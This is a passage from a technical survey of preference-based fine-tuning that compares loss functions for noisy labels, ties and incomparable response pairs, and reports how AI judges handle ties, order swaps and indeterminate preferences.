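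But the cancellation depends on an even split. If 78% of labellers choose the longer summary, DPO trained on that pair alone stops widening the gap when it predicts 78%. The sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap widens beyond that point, so training turns the labellers' tendency into a near-certainty. Liang and colleagues add a small amount of DPO's loss to their own largely symmetric loss because DPO gives less extreme probabilities, which they think could keep models from discriminating against minorities.

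Nishimori and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss did better than DPO at every flip rate. On UltraFeedback with 40% flips, it won 60.7% of comparisons, against 55.5% for DPO. With no flips, it won 63.3%, against 60.3% for DPO. The gain without flips might come from noise or coin tosses in the original labels, or the loss might suit this model better.

### A flip rate for each pair

All the losses so far apply one rule to every label. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead estimate a separate flip rate $\varepsilon_i$ for each pair. If $p=\sigma(z)$ is the model's probability that the recorded winner is really better, their loss is

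$$-\log\big((1-\varepsilon_i)\,p+\varepsilon_i\,(1-p)\big)$$

When $\varepsilon_i=0.5$, the expression in brackets equals one half for any $p$, so the label has no effect on training, even if it is the pair's only label. Xu and colleagues interpret a rate of 0.5 as inherent ambiguity and consider it an advantage that their method filters out such pairs automatically.

The following table compares the weights. A positive number means the gap widens in favour of the recorded winner, and a negative number means it narrows. The last column shows the average effect of coin tosses on a pair in which one response already leads by 2.

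| Loss | Label agrees with a lead of 2 | Scores are equal | Label contradicts a lead of 2 | Average over coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | −0.38 |
| Softened, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | −0.08 | 0.30 | 0.68 | −0.38 |
| Corrected, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.21 | −0.38 |
| Sigmoid | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Pair-specific, $\varepsilon_i=0.2$ | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
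| Pair-specific, $\varepsilon_i=0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In theory, the pair-specific loss handles incomparable pairs best, but it is hard to tell which pairs should get a flip rate of 0.5. Xu and colleagues predict the rate from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model and their current scores, using the average and the difference of each. None of these measures whether the criteria conflict. For example, an accurate but incomplete summary and a complete but inaccurate one can be equally long and equally fluent. Evenly split labels don't identify incomparable pairs either, because they fit equal scores with no flips just as well as they fit a flip rate of 0.5 with any scores. If the estimated rate is above 0.5, the loss can reverse the label, which on an incomparable pair replaces one arbitrary winner with another.

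*DPO-PRO* also treats weak preferences differently, by penalising overconfidence where the preference signal is weak. That would suit coin-toss pairs, but a developer with only one forced label per pair needs another way to tell where the signal is weak.

There is also a case for leaving coin-toss pairs in. The −0.38 in the last column means that, on average, DPO pulls the two scores in such a pair back together. When the scores are equal, the model keeps the relative probabilities it gave the two responses before training. Coin-toss pairs can therefore act as regularisation, holding the model near its starting point where the labels offer no guidance. Researchers have tried adding near-equal pairs to DPO's data, but those are ties rather than incomparable pairs. With incomparable pairs, the pull has a side effect. Drawing B towards both A and C also draws A and C together, which is why the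 fitted probability of A beating C fell from 95% to 79% in the earlier example. When Gao and colleagues tried to counter noise with more regularisation, by raising $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, it generally didn't help.

### Removing suspect labels

Developers can also try to find and discard bad labels. Many methods look for labels that contradict the model. Liang and colleagues alternate between training and dropping the labels with the largest loss, and recommend dropping 20% of them. For Llama-2-7B on TL;DR, they had flipped 60% of the dropped labels themselves. Ranking labels by DPO's loss lowered that share to about 34%.

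With 40% of the labels flipped, Mistral-7B won 82.7% of comparisons on UltraFeedback after DPO, 86.3% with the new loss, and 88.1% with filtering added. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part, but in these figures the new loss adds 3.6 points and filtering only 1.8. Their method also beat DPO by 16 points on TL;DR with no labels flipped, and they conclude that the original labels contain a lot of noise. However, the full method also samples new responses from the model and adds some of them to the data as losers, which could explain part of the gain.

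This kind of filter can backfire on incomparable pairs. In the earlier example, random picks on a thousand prompts split 500 to 500 between the accurate and the complete response. If the model leans slightly towards accuracy, the 500 labels that favour completeness have the larger losses. If the filter drops many of them, the remaining labellers seem to agree that accuracy matters more, and the next round of training strengthens the model's lean.

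Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, compared each response's rating with the model's predictions for responses of similar meaning, and left out a fixed share of the ratings that fit worst. This carries the same risk. They also used Cleanlab, a tool for finding likely labelling errors, to estimate the noise in public datasets. The estimates range from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 47.8% for SHP, with 6.1% for UltraFeedback and 39.0% for Anthropic's dialogues. A flagged label may reflect a mistake, a minority taste or a forced pick between incomparable responses. Labels that follow a common habit are easy to predict, so the tool is unlikely to flag them.

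Cao and colleagues don't delete labels but estimate how likely each one is to be correct, given the labeller's reliability $\eta$ and the model's current probability $p$ for the recorded winner:

$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Training then gives weight $w$ to the label and $1-w$ to its opposite, updates the reliability estimates, and repeats. *RE-PO*, which aims to make existing training methods robust to unreliable labels, reports gains in win rate of up to 7.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, with Mistral and Llama 3 models. The method assumes that every pair has a collective preference which labellers report more or less reliably, and it treats differences in values as noise around that preference. It attributes the noise to annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise, and adversarial or low-effort feedback, none of which describes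 a careful, competent labeller who finds neither response better. If such a labeller has 90% reliability and chooses between A and B by coin toss, and the model is undecided, $w$ is 0.9, so the random label is treated as 90% likely to be correct. Once training on that label has raised $p$ to 0.7, $w$ rises to 0.95.

A filter is safer if it ignores which response won. Gao and colleagues dropped every pair whose two scores were close, regardless of its label. This consistently improved results when the errors fell mostly on close pairs, even when it removed more than half the data, but it didn't help when label flips were spread evenly over all pairs. This was a best case, though, because they measured closeness with the same reward model that defined the correct labels.

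A developer would have to use a reward model trained on the forced picks. In the example with random picks, that model gives A a 79% chance of beating C, and gives the likelier winner in each pair with B a 66% chance. Dropping every pair below 70% would remove only the two incomparable pairs. But if labellers usually settle those pairs by length, the best fit gives B a 90% chance of beating C, so the filter would keep that pair, which would look like one of the clearest in the data.

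## Is it enough to let labellers declare a tie?

A developer who filters labels after they have been collected has to guess which picks were arbitrary. Asking the labeller is simpler, and developers have tried several ways of doing this since 2017.

### What developers have done with undecided pairs

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early study of preference training, labellers compared short clips of an agent's behaviour. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. The training data counted a tie as half a win for each clip and excluded pairs that labellers couldn't compare.

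The later forms described here have no separate option for incomparable pairs. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's work on a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser, treated ties as 50% labels. If $z$ is the gap between the two scores and $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$ is the usual loss, a 50% label contributes

$$\tfrac12\,\ell(z)+\tfrac12\,\ell(-z)$$

The loss for a 50% label is exactly the average loss when labellers toss a coin. The label therefore removes the randomness of individual picks but has the same average effect on the scores. It helps more when labellers would otherwise choose by habit. In the earlier example, labellers who usually settled pairs by length moved summary B to the top of the ranking. If they declare ties instead, B stays in the middle.

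For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked labellers whether their chosen response was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Labellers had to name a winner even when they chose the lowest grade. That grade could mean that the responses were nearly equal, that a fact was missing, or that neither response was better.

Meta again collected four grades for Llama 3, but merged "significantly better" with "better" and discarded the rest, according to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the DPO training that followed mostly used the most recent batches of preference data. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Qwen2 avoided close pairs in another way, by sampling several responses to a prompt,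 scoring them with a reward model, and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

Discarding the lower grades removes incomparable pairs only if labellers give them low grades. A labeller who picks the accurate summary A over the complete summary B may well call it "better" rather than "slightly better", because a wrong notice period is a serious fault.

More recent datasets offer a neutral answer. HelpSteer3 (2025) grades each pair from −3 to +3. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues train reward models on it in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), and interpret a zero as "approximately equal" or as the labeller being unsure. However, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that most existing methods ignore how much worse the losing response is, treating a marginally worse response the same as one that contains harmful content.

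### Giving ties a probability

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a tie, since the two winning probabilities always add up to one. Statisticians proposed two extensions that allow ties decades ago, and Chen and colleagues adapted both to DPO.

Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, starts with the labeller's perception. Suppose one response is really better by $d$, and the labeller perceives $d$ plus some random error that follows the logistic distribution. If the labeller picks the first response whenever the perceived gap is positive, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. Rao and Kupper add a threshold $\alpha$, below which the labeller can't tell the difference and declares a tie:

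$$\begin{aligned}P(\text{first wins})&=\sigma(d-\alpha)\\P(\text{second wins})&=\sigma(-d-\alpha)\\P(\text{tie})&=1-\sigma(d-\alpha)-\sigma(-d-\alpha)\end{aligned}$$

When $\alpha=0$, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha=\log 3\approx1.1$, so two equally good responses tie half the time.

Davidson's version, from 1970, starts with two requirements instead. The odds between the two possible winners should remain what they are in the Bradley-Terry model, $e^{d}$ to 1, which isn't true in Rao and Kupper's model. The probability of a tie should also be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. The first requirement means that we can write the winning probabilities as $c\,e^{d/2}$ and $c\,e^{-d/2}$ for some number $c$. Their geometric mean is $c$, so the probability of a tie is $2\nu c$, where $\nu$ controls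 how common ties are. The three probabilities must add up to one, which gives

$$c=\frac{1}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}$$

Setting $\nu=1$ again makes equal responses tie half the time. The formula then describes a labeller who makes two independent Bradley-Terry judgements, each with half the real gap, and declares a tie if the two disagree.

| Gap $d$ | Bradley-Terry: better response wins | Rao-Kupper: wins | Rao-Kupper: tie | Davidson: wins | Davidson: tie |
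|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 48% | 42% | 39% | 47% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 25% | 53% | 39% |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 5% | 78% | 21% |

In both models, ties are most likely when the scores are equal and become rarer as the gap grows. This describes two summaries that differ in a few words reasonably well, but it describes A and B poorly, because the labeller can easily see how they differ.

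To get the DPO versions, Chen and colleagues replace $d$ with DPO's own gap $z$, computed from the language model's probabilities. With the Rao-Kupper model, the losses for a win and for a tie are, up to a constant,

$$\begin{aligned}\ell_{\text{win}}(z)&=-\log\sigma(z-\alpha)\\\ell_{\text{tie}}(z)&=-\log\sigma(z-\alpha)-\log\sigma(-z-\alpha)\end{aligned}$$

The loss for a win is DPO's loss shifted by $\alpha$, so training pushes for a wider gap before it eases off. The loss for a tie is lowest at $z=0$. If one response leads by 2, these are the weights with which each treatment changes the gap:

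| Treatment of a pair without a winner | Weight when one response leads by 2 |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0 |
| Davidson tie | −0.23 |
| 50% label in ordinary DPO | −0.38 |
| Rao-Kupper tie | −0.67 |

All three tie labels move the two responses' scores closer together, and the Rao-Kupper label has the strongest effect. This is the right correction when the responses are nearly equal.

### What near-equal pairs did to DPO

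Chen and colleagues tested these losses on translation from Chinese and French into English, using a 7-billion-parameter model, and on TL;DR summaries, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model. No substantial preference dataset included ties, because labelling guidelines typically ruled them out, so the researchers made their own ties.

For translation, the researchers sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of how well a translation matches a human reference. They paired the highest and lowest scorers as a pair with a clear winner, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tie. For summaries, they trained a model with DPO on the whole dataset and, for each prompt, treated the pair with the smallest gap under that model as a tie, which made about 15% of the pairs ties.

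They then trained ordinary DPO on the clear pairs alone and on the clear and tied pairs together. Ordinary DPO needs a winner for every pair, so in each tied pair they used the response that scored slightly higher. They trained the two tie-aware versions on the same combined data, but with the ties marked. Chen and colleagues repeated each run with different values of $\beta$, which sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The table gives the best result for each method and the smallest drift (Kullback-Leibler divergence) at which it occurred. It excludes one Chinese run of DPO on clear pairs, which scored 67.7 but drifted by 174 and produced long, repetitive translations that BLEURT did not penalise.

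| Method and data | Chinese-English: BLEURT | Drift | TL;DR: win rate | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs | 67.1 | 29.0 | 71.5% | 57.1 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 | 69.5% | 70.7 |
| Rao-Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| Davidson version, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 | 71.5% | 54.1 |

Adding tied pairs to the training data lowered ordinary DPO's best scores. On the Chinese task, the tie-aware versions matched DPO trained on clear pairs while staying much closer to the starting model. On summaries, the Rao-Kupper version had a lower peak but did better than DPO at a similar drift from the starting model. It won 68.0% of comparisons at a drift of 12.5, while ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs won 63.7% at 10.0 and 62.5% at 26.8.

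The reduction in drift is a clearer finding than the differences in quality, which are small. On French, the best scores of all four methods are between 76.4 and 76.6, and some of the high-scoring models had the same fault as the excluded run. The win rates for summaries come from 256 prompts, so each has a margin of error of about ±6 points.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the trained models could tell ties from clear preferences. They built 3,980 new pairs of each type from another set of Chinese sentences and used the Rao-Kupper formula to turn each model's gap into a verdict: first wins, second wins or tie. These are the shares of correct verdicts at $\beta=0.1$:

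| Method and data | All pairs | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao-Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |

Answering "tie" every time would score 50%, so the 60.1% is weak. The improvement to 73.1% comes entirely from the tied pairs. Accuracy on clear pairs fell by almost 13 points because the model now classifies some of them as ties.

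The model trained only on clear pairs did badly on ties because it was overconfident, usually giving one translation a probability near 100%. Its gaps on tied pairs averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version. If developers discard undecided pairs, the model won't necessarily be neutral about them and may develop strong preferences that no label supports.

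However, none of this shows what happens with incomparable responses. The ties were constructed from responses that were nearly equal on a single score. Some of these pairs may still be incomparable, since two translations with different faults can get the same BLEURT score, but nobody checked. In one test on summaries, Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair. The win rate of ordinary DPO barely changed, from 58.6% to 60.9%, which fits with the two responses being about equally good. Swapping might matter more if the two responses had large and opposite faults.

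### How much better is the winner?

A bare comparison also leaves out how strong the preference is. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that this can matter even with unlimited, error-free labels. They imagine a model that has learned several strategies for answering, such as working carefully or answering directly, but can't always tell which strategy suits a prompt. Training then has to choose a strategy that does well on the whole. Here is a version of their example, with three prompts that the model can't tell apart:

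| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Comparisons won | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Strategy 3 is easily the best overall, but it doesn't come first on any prompt. Standard preference training favours strategy 1, which wins more comparisons. The labels would be the same if strategy 3 were worth only 0.1 on each prompt, for a total of 0.3, so no method could recover the right answer from them. Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar problem when people differ in what they want. Here it arises with a single set of values, because one strategy has to serve many prompts.

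Zhao and colleagues prove that for any starting model and any training method, there is some set of values for which the best attainable model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. They assume that every response has one overall value combining correctness, style and so on. Their result is therefore about missing information on how strongly people prefer one response to another, and it would hold even if all responses were comparable.

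Graded labels supply some of this information. A labeller could mark strategy 3 as "slightly worse" than strategy 1 on the first two prompts and "significantly better" on the third. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three common ways to use such grades:

| Method | Change to the usual loss | Example settings, strongest grade first |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, as in Llama 2 | Require a wider gap for stronger preferences | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
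| Scaling, as in HelpSteer2 | Multiply the loss by the strength | 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft labels | Treat the grade as a probability of winning | 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% |

The margin method uses the same formula as a Rao-Kupper win, $-\log\sigma(z-m)$, but with a larger $m$ for stronger preferences. In Meta's tests for *Llama 2*, it made the reward model more accurate on pairs where one response was much better than the other. It also pushed the scores towards two extremes, more so with larger margins.

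Liu and colleagues argue for soft labels by interpreting a label as an estimate of the share of the population that prefers the first response, so that a tie is 0.5 and "slightly better" might be 0.75. They suggest putting these percentages in the instructions to labellers. They prove that if the estimates are right on average, finer grades lower a standard measure of how easily a model fits random noise, without changing the average loss with unlimited data.

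The experiment used graded labels simulated from the scores of a large reward model. On RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, a small Llama model scored 76.7% when trained on plain wins and losses, 80.2% with ties added, and 81.0% with five grades. A small Gemma model improved from 82.4% to 85.8% with ties, and five grades brought no further improvement.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share that were ties. Between 0% and 75% ties, accuracy on RewardBench changed by only 2 to 2.5 points, in no consistent direction. When every pair was a tie, accuracy fell to 44% for Llama and 49% for Gemma, because a model that gives every response the same score fits such data perfectly.

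Interpreting a tie as a prediction that half the population would choose A doesn't suit an incomparable pair, because a labeller who can't rank A and B isn't making that prediction. If forced to choose, 78% of people might pick A because they put accuracy first, even though many of them would also have preferred to leave the pair unranked.

Liu and colleagues object to the Rao-Kupper model because it needs an extra setting, and more of them for a finer scale. Afsharrad and colleagues remove most of this difficulty by learning the settings from the data. They place several thresholds along the line of possible gaps. If the perceived gap falls between the two innermost thresholds, the label is zero. Beyond them lie "slightly better", "better" and so on, in both directions. With only two thresholds, at $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, this is the Rao-Kupper model. Take thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on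 each side, for example, and a real gap of 2. The most likely label is "better", with a probability of

$$\sigma(3-2)-\sigma(1.5-2)\approx35\%$$

and the probability of a zero is about 11%.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models as reward models on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3 and tested them on two benchmarks. The version with mirrored thresholds had the highest average in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, but the gains varied a lot. With Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2, that version scored 84.3% on RewardBench, against 80.2% for the best of the three older methods. With Zephyr-7B on the same data, it scored 76.8%, below the 80.7% for soft labels.

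The learned thresholds were more useful for predicting strength. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the new method predicted the exact grade for 29.7% and came within one grade for 72.5%. When Afsharrad and colleagues added thresholds to the older models after training, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%.

The method also made fewer and milder errors than a plain Bradley-Terry model. On RewardBench it gave the wrong response a higher score 282 times instead of 433, and by 0.5 points on average instead of 3.8. The smaller average is less impressive than it looks because training penalises large thresholds, which probably shrinks all the scores, right and wrong alike.

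Developers without graded labels can try to estimate the strength of a preference. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogues and, for each pair, averaged the gap between the two responses' scores. In one pair with a gap near zero, the user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of programme they want.

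Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs by this estimate and trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on pairs between the 20th and 40th percentiles, where the estimated strength was close to zero, were right about half the time. Models trained on the lowest fifth, where the ten original models mostly disagreed with the label, did worse than chance. Wang and colleagues propose soft labels, which give a pair with no estimated gap a label of about 50%.

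This would work well for the running example, but the estimate, like a filter based on a reward model, reproduces any habit labellers have, such as choosing between incomparable responses by length.

Grades also have a more basic problem with incomparable responses, because they all lie on one line, from much worse through equal to much better. Suppose response A is much more accurate than response B, but B is more complete. "Slightly better" is wrong because the responses aren't close, and "much better" is wrong in either direction. That leaves only zero, the grade for a tie, and the reward model then treats the two responses as equal.

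### How ties erase real preferences

Such a zero also does damage on other pairs. The earlier example had unlimited labels, split equally among the pairs, and 95% of labellers preferred A to C. Suppose the same holds here, but everyone declares B tied with both A and C.

As with the coin tosses, B's score ends up halfway between the other two, at some distance $d$ from each, and A and C move closer together. In the Rao-Kupper model, the scores settle where the pull of a tie balances the push from the labels on A and C:

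$$\sigma(\alpha+d)-\sigma(\alpha-d)=0.95\,\sigma(\alpha-2d)-0.05\,\sigma(\alpha+2d)$$

With $\alpha=\log3$, the solution is $d\approx0.82$, which puts A about 1.64 above C. Without the two ties, the gap would be 4.00. The other methods shrink it by a similar proportion, and 50% labels give the same result as coin tosses:

| How the model treats ties | Gap between A and C without the ties | Gap with the ties | Prediction for A and C with the ties |
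|---|---|---|---|
| 50% labels | 2.94 | 1.33 | A wins 79%, C wins 21% |
| Rao-Kupper | 4.00 | 1.64 | A wins 63%, tie 31%, C wins 6% |
| Davidson | 5.89 | 2.65 | A wins 62%, tie 33%, C wins 4% |

Both tie-aware models predict that about a third of labellers will call A and C equal, although none did. More responses like B make this error worse. If ten different summaries tie with both A and C, 50% labels reduce A's predicted chance of beating C to 57%, even though almost every labeller prefers A. The labellers who declared those ties meant only that they had no preference between one of the ten summaries and A or C.

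A good reply to this argument is that the thresholds in the table are fixed, and a larger one would let B tie with both A and C while A still beats C. If A is 7 points above B, B is 7 points above C, and the threshold is 10, the Rao-Kupper model predicts a tie in 95% of comparisons between B and either of the others, and a win for A in 98% of comparisons with C. People's judgements of near-equal things often work like this, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

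But the reply stops working when we bring back summary D, which is B without the bullet points. B beats D for the same reason that A beats C. Neither A nor C is comparable to B or D, and labellers declare a tie in all four of those pairs. To represent this with a threshold, the gaps between A and C and between B and D must both exceed $\alpha$, while the gaps in the other pairs must not. Now compare

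$$(s_A-s_C)+(s_B-s_D)=(s_A-s_D)+(s_B-s_C)$$

The two sides are equal whatever the scores are. But the left must be more than $2\alpha$ and the right can't be, so no choice of scores and threshold works. Extra thresholds for stronger preferences don't help, since they divide up the same gap.

With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best fit gives A and B one score and C and D another. The model therefore makes the same prediction for A against C as for A against D, even though A nearly always beats C and every labeller called A and D a tie. If each tie is recorded as a 50% label, the model gives A a 72.5% chance of winning, halfway between A's 95% win rate against C and the 50% label against D.

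A reward model could instead assign each response a probability for every rating on a scale, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes. The probability that one response beats another is then the chance that a rating drawn at random from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's. Training can also use labels that mark individual responses as good, normal or bad. The paper's 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o. Adding the quality labels changed the average by less than one point at every model size.

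This model can represent the first three summaries. Let A always score 6 and C always score 5, and let B score either 9 or 1 with equal probability. A then always beats C, and B has even odds against both. But D is again a problem. If D scores 8 or 0 with equal probability, it has even odds against A and C, as it should, but B beats it only 75% of the time. The model draws each score independently, so B sometimes gets its low score when D gets its high one, even though the two summaries contain the same text.

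Even a reward model that predicts every tie correctly may still lead the language model to favour one tied response over another. The usual reinforcement learning trains the language model to get a higher score and doesn't use the predicted probability of a tie. In the example with a threshold of 10, the reward model predicts that labellers will call B and C equal, but B still scores 7 points more than C. A small gap between near-equal responses does little harm, but this gap is large and exists only because B's score had to fall somewhere between those of A and C.

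## Can AI judges tell when two responses are incomparable?

Changes to the loss or the reward model help with incomparable pairs only if the labels identify those pairs. The labeller is often an AI judge. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for example, labelled the two largest of the four open datasets described earlier. Adding an "incomparable" option to a judge's prompt is easy, but it helps only if the judge picks it for the right pairs. If the judge never picks it, the forced picks remain, and if the judge picks it too often, the dataset loses good labels, such as A over C.

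### Reasoning about stated preferences

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can recognise when a list of preferences doesn't determine the answer to a question. For one set of tests, they generated random partial orders by taking a hidden complete ranking of 100 items and revealing 50, 80 or 150 randomly chosen comparisons from it. The model saw only these comparisons and had to say whether one item was preferred to another. Sometimes the answer follows by transitivity from a chain of comparisons. If no chain connects the two items in either direction, they are incomparable, and the correct response is that the question has no answer.

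Hosseini and colleagues put each type of question 30 times to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The free-form prompt gave no hint that the answer might be missing. A multiple-choice version listed "there is not enough information to decide" among the options. These are the shares of incomparable pairs that each model recognised:

| Model | Free-form, 50 comparisons | Free-form, 80 | Free-form, 150 | Option listed |
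|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 63% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 7% | 0% | 100% |

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a definite answer to an unanswerable question, it usually compared the two items by how many others each beat or lost to. Gemini sometimes did the same and sometimes assumed the question contained a typo. In 40% of such cases it acknowledged that no chain existed and picked an item anyway, although the prompt didn't require a winner.

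Listing the option looks like a complete cure, but a model that chose it every time would also score 100%. So we need the results for pairs that do have an answer. With 150 comparisons and a chain of length nine between the two items, the models were right this often:

| Model | Free-form | Option listed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23% | 10% |
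| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10% |

Only Gemini gained from the option without losing anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could find every chain, but stopped committing to most of its answers when the prompt included the option. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B tended to stop searching early in either format, which makes their near-perfect scores on incomparable pairs less impressive. They did find all the short, length-three chains in the free-form version.

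The harm from overusing the "incomparable" option depends on how many pairs are really incomparable. Suppose 10 pairs in 100 are, a judge behaves like Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the option listed, and all its errors are refusals to decide. It would correctly mark those 10 pairs and wrongly mark about 60 others, so only one "incomparable" label in seven would be right. This is a pessimistic case, because judging two summaries doesn't involve tracing a chain of nine comparisons.

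These tests also concern stated preferences rather than the quality of real responses. The comparisons came from a hidden complete ranking, so every "incomparable" pair had a correct order, but the model lacked the information to find it. This is closer to the case of the labeller who can't follow the boiler clause than to the conflict between A and B.

Another of their tasks is closer to a conflict between criteria. The model gets one person's ranking of single items and must say which of two bundles that person prefers. Suppose the ranking is pizza, sushi, burgers, soup, and the bundles are pizza with soup and sushi with burgers. The ranking alone doesn't determine the preferred bundle, because pizza beats sushi but soup loses to burgers. Similarly, the list of met and unmet criteria doesn't determine whether A or B is better.

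All four models nearly always picked the bundle that contained the highest-ranked item. When the ranking didn't settle which bundle was better, they recognised this in only 0–20% of cases, depending on the model and the type of ranking. When one bundle did dominate, they were right at least 85% of the time. They followed the same rule even when the other bundle held more than 20 items and the one they picked held only one. Describing the items as meals instead of codes made no real difference for the two models that Hosseini and colleagues retested. Letting models write code didn't help either, because they wrote the same rule into their programs. Few answers flagged the rule as an assumption, and crediting those that did raised the scores by at most 17 points.

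Slovic's students did this less consistently, choosing by the more important criterion 78% of the time. A judge that put accuracy first and applied the same rule to text would label both A and C better than B every time. These results don't show whether models do this when they judge real responses, and all four models now have successors, which may do better.

### What AI judges do with ties

Tests on real answers have mostly concerned ties. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes 102 prompts with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model earns credit for scoring all the correct answers above all the incorrect ones. It also has to keep the gap between the two groups larger than the spread among the correct answers. A model that gives "red" 5 points, "green" 4 and "brown" 1 passes, because the gap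 is 3 and the spread is 1.

On this test, Contextual AI's two LMUnit models scored about 90 out of 100, Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67.2. But the test can't show whether a judge recognises a conflict. Red and green are equally good answers, so a judge can pass perfectly by giving each answer a single score. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) dropped the ties because they didn't fit its evaluation, which reduced the benchmark from 1,865 cases to 1,763.

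Judges that have a tie option use it at very different rates. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and called only 4.25% of the single-turn pairs ties, including cases where both responses were poor. Human voters on the site call ties far more often. Partly because it called so few ties, GPT-4.1 chose the opposite winner from the human voter 1,102 times, compared with 817 for a method that checks which key facts each response contains.

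*Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) had two models judge the same simulated interviews. GPT-4o declared a tie in 32% of comparisons and Llama 3.3 in 17%. They gave the same verdict 30.5–76.5% of the time, depending on which interviews they compared. Agreement rose to between 86.5% and 99% when a tie from one judge counted as agreeing with any verdict from the other, but this measure doesn't show whether the two judges declared ties on the same pairs.

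Equal scores from a judge that sees one response at a time are even weaker evidence that the responses are incomparable. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 gave equal scores to both responses in 3,662 pairs where one was better according to the reference used for evaluation. When GPT-5 saw both responses together, it named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. Most of these ties came from GPT-5's coarse scoring.

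### Order effects and cycles

Another possible sign of indecision is a verdict that changes when the developer swaps the order of the two responses. Such changes are common. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges on 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The verdicts differed in 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. A tie option doesn't prevent this. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot responses, eight judges could answer A, B or tie, and swapping the order still produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average and 24.4% of the time for the most consistent judge.

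Some of these changes reflect close calls. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models pick the more relevant of two search passages and counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. These ties made up 24% to 45% of pairs and were more common when the passages were closer in relevance. The judges rarely chose the worse passage in both orders. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that order matters most when the gap in quality is small.

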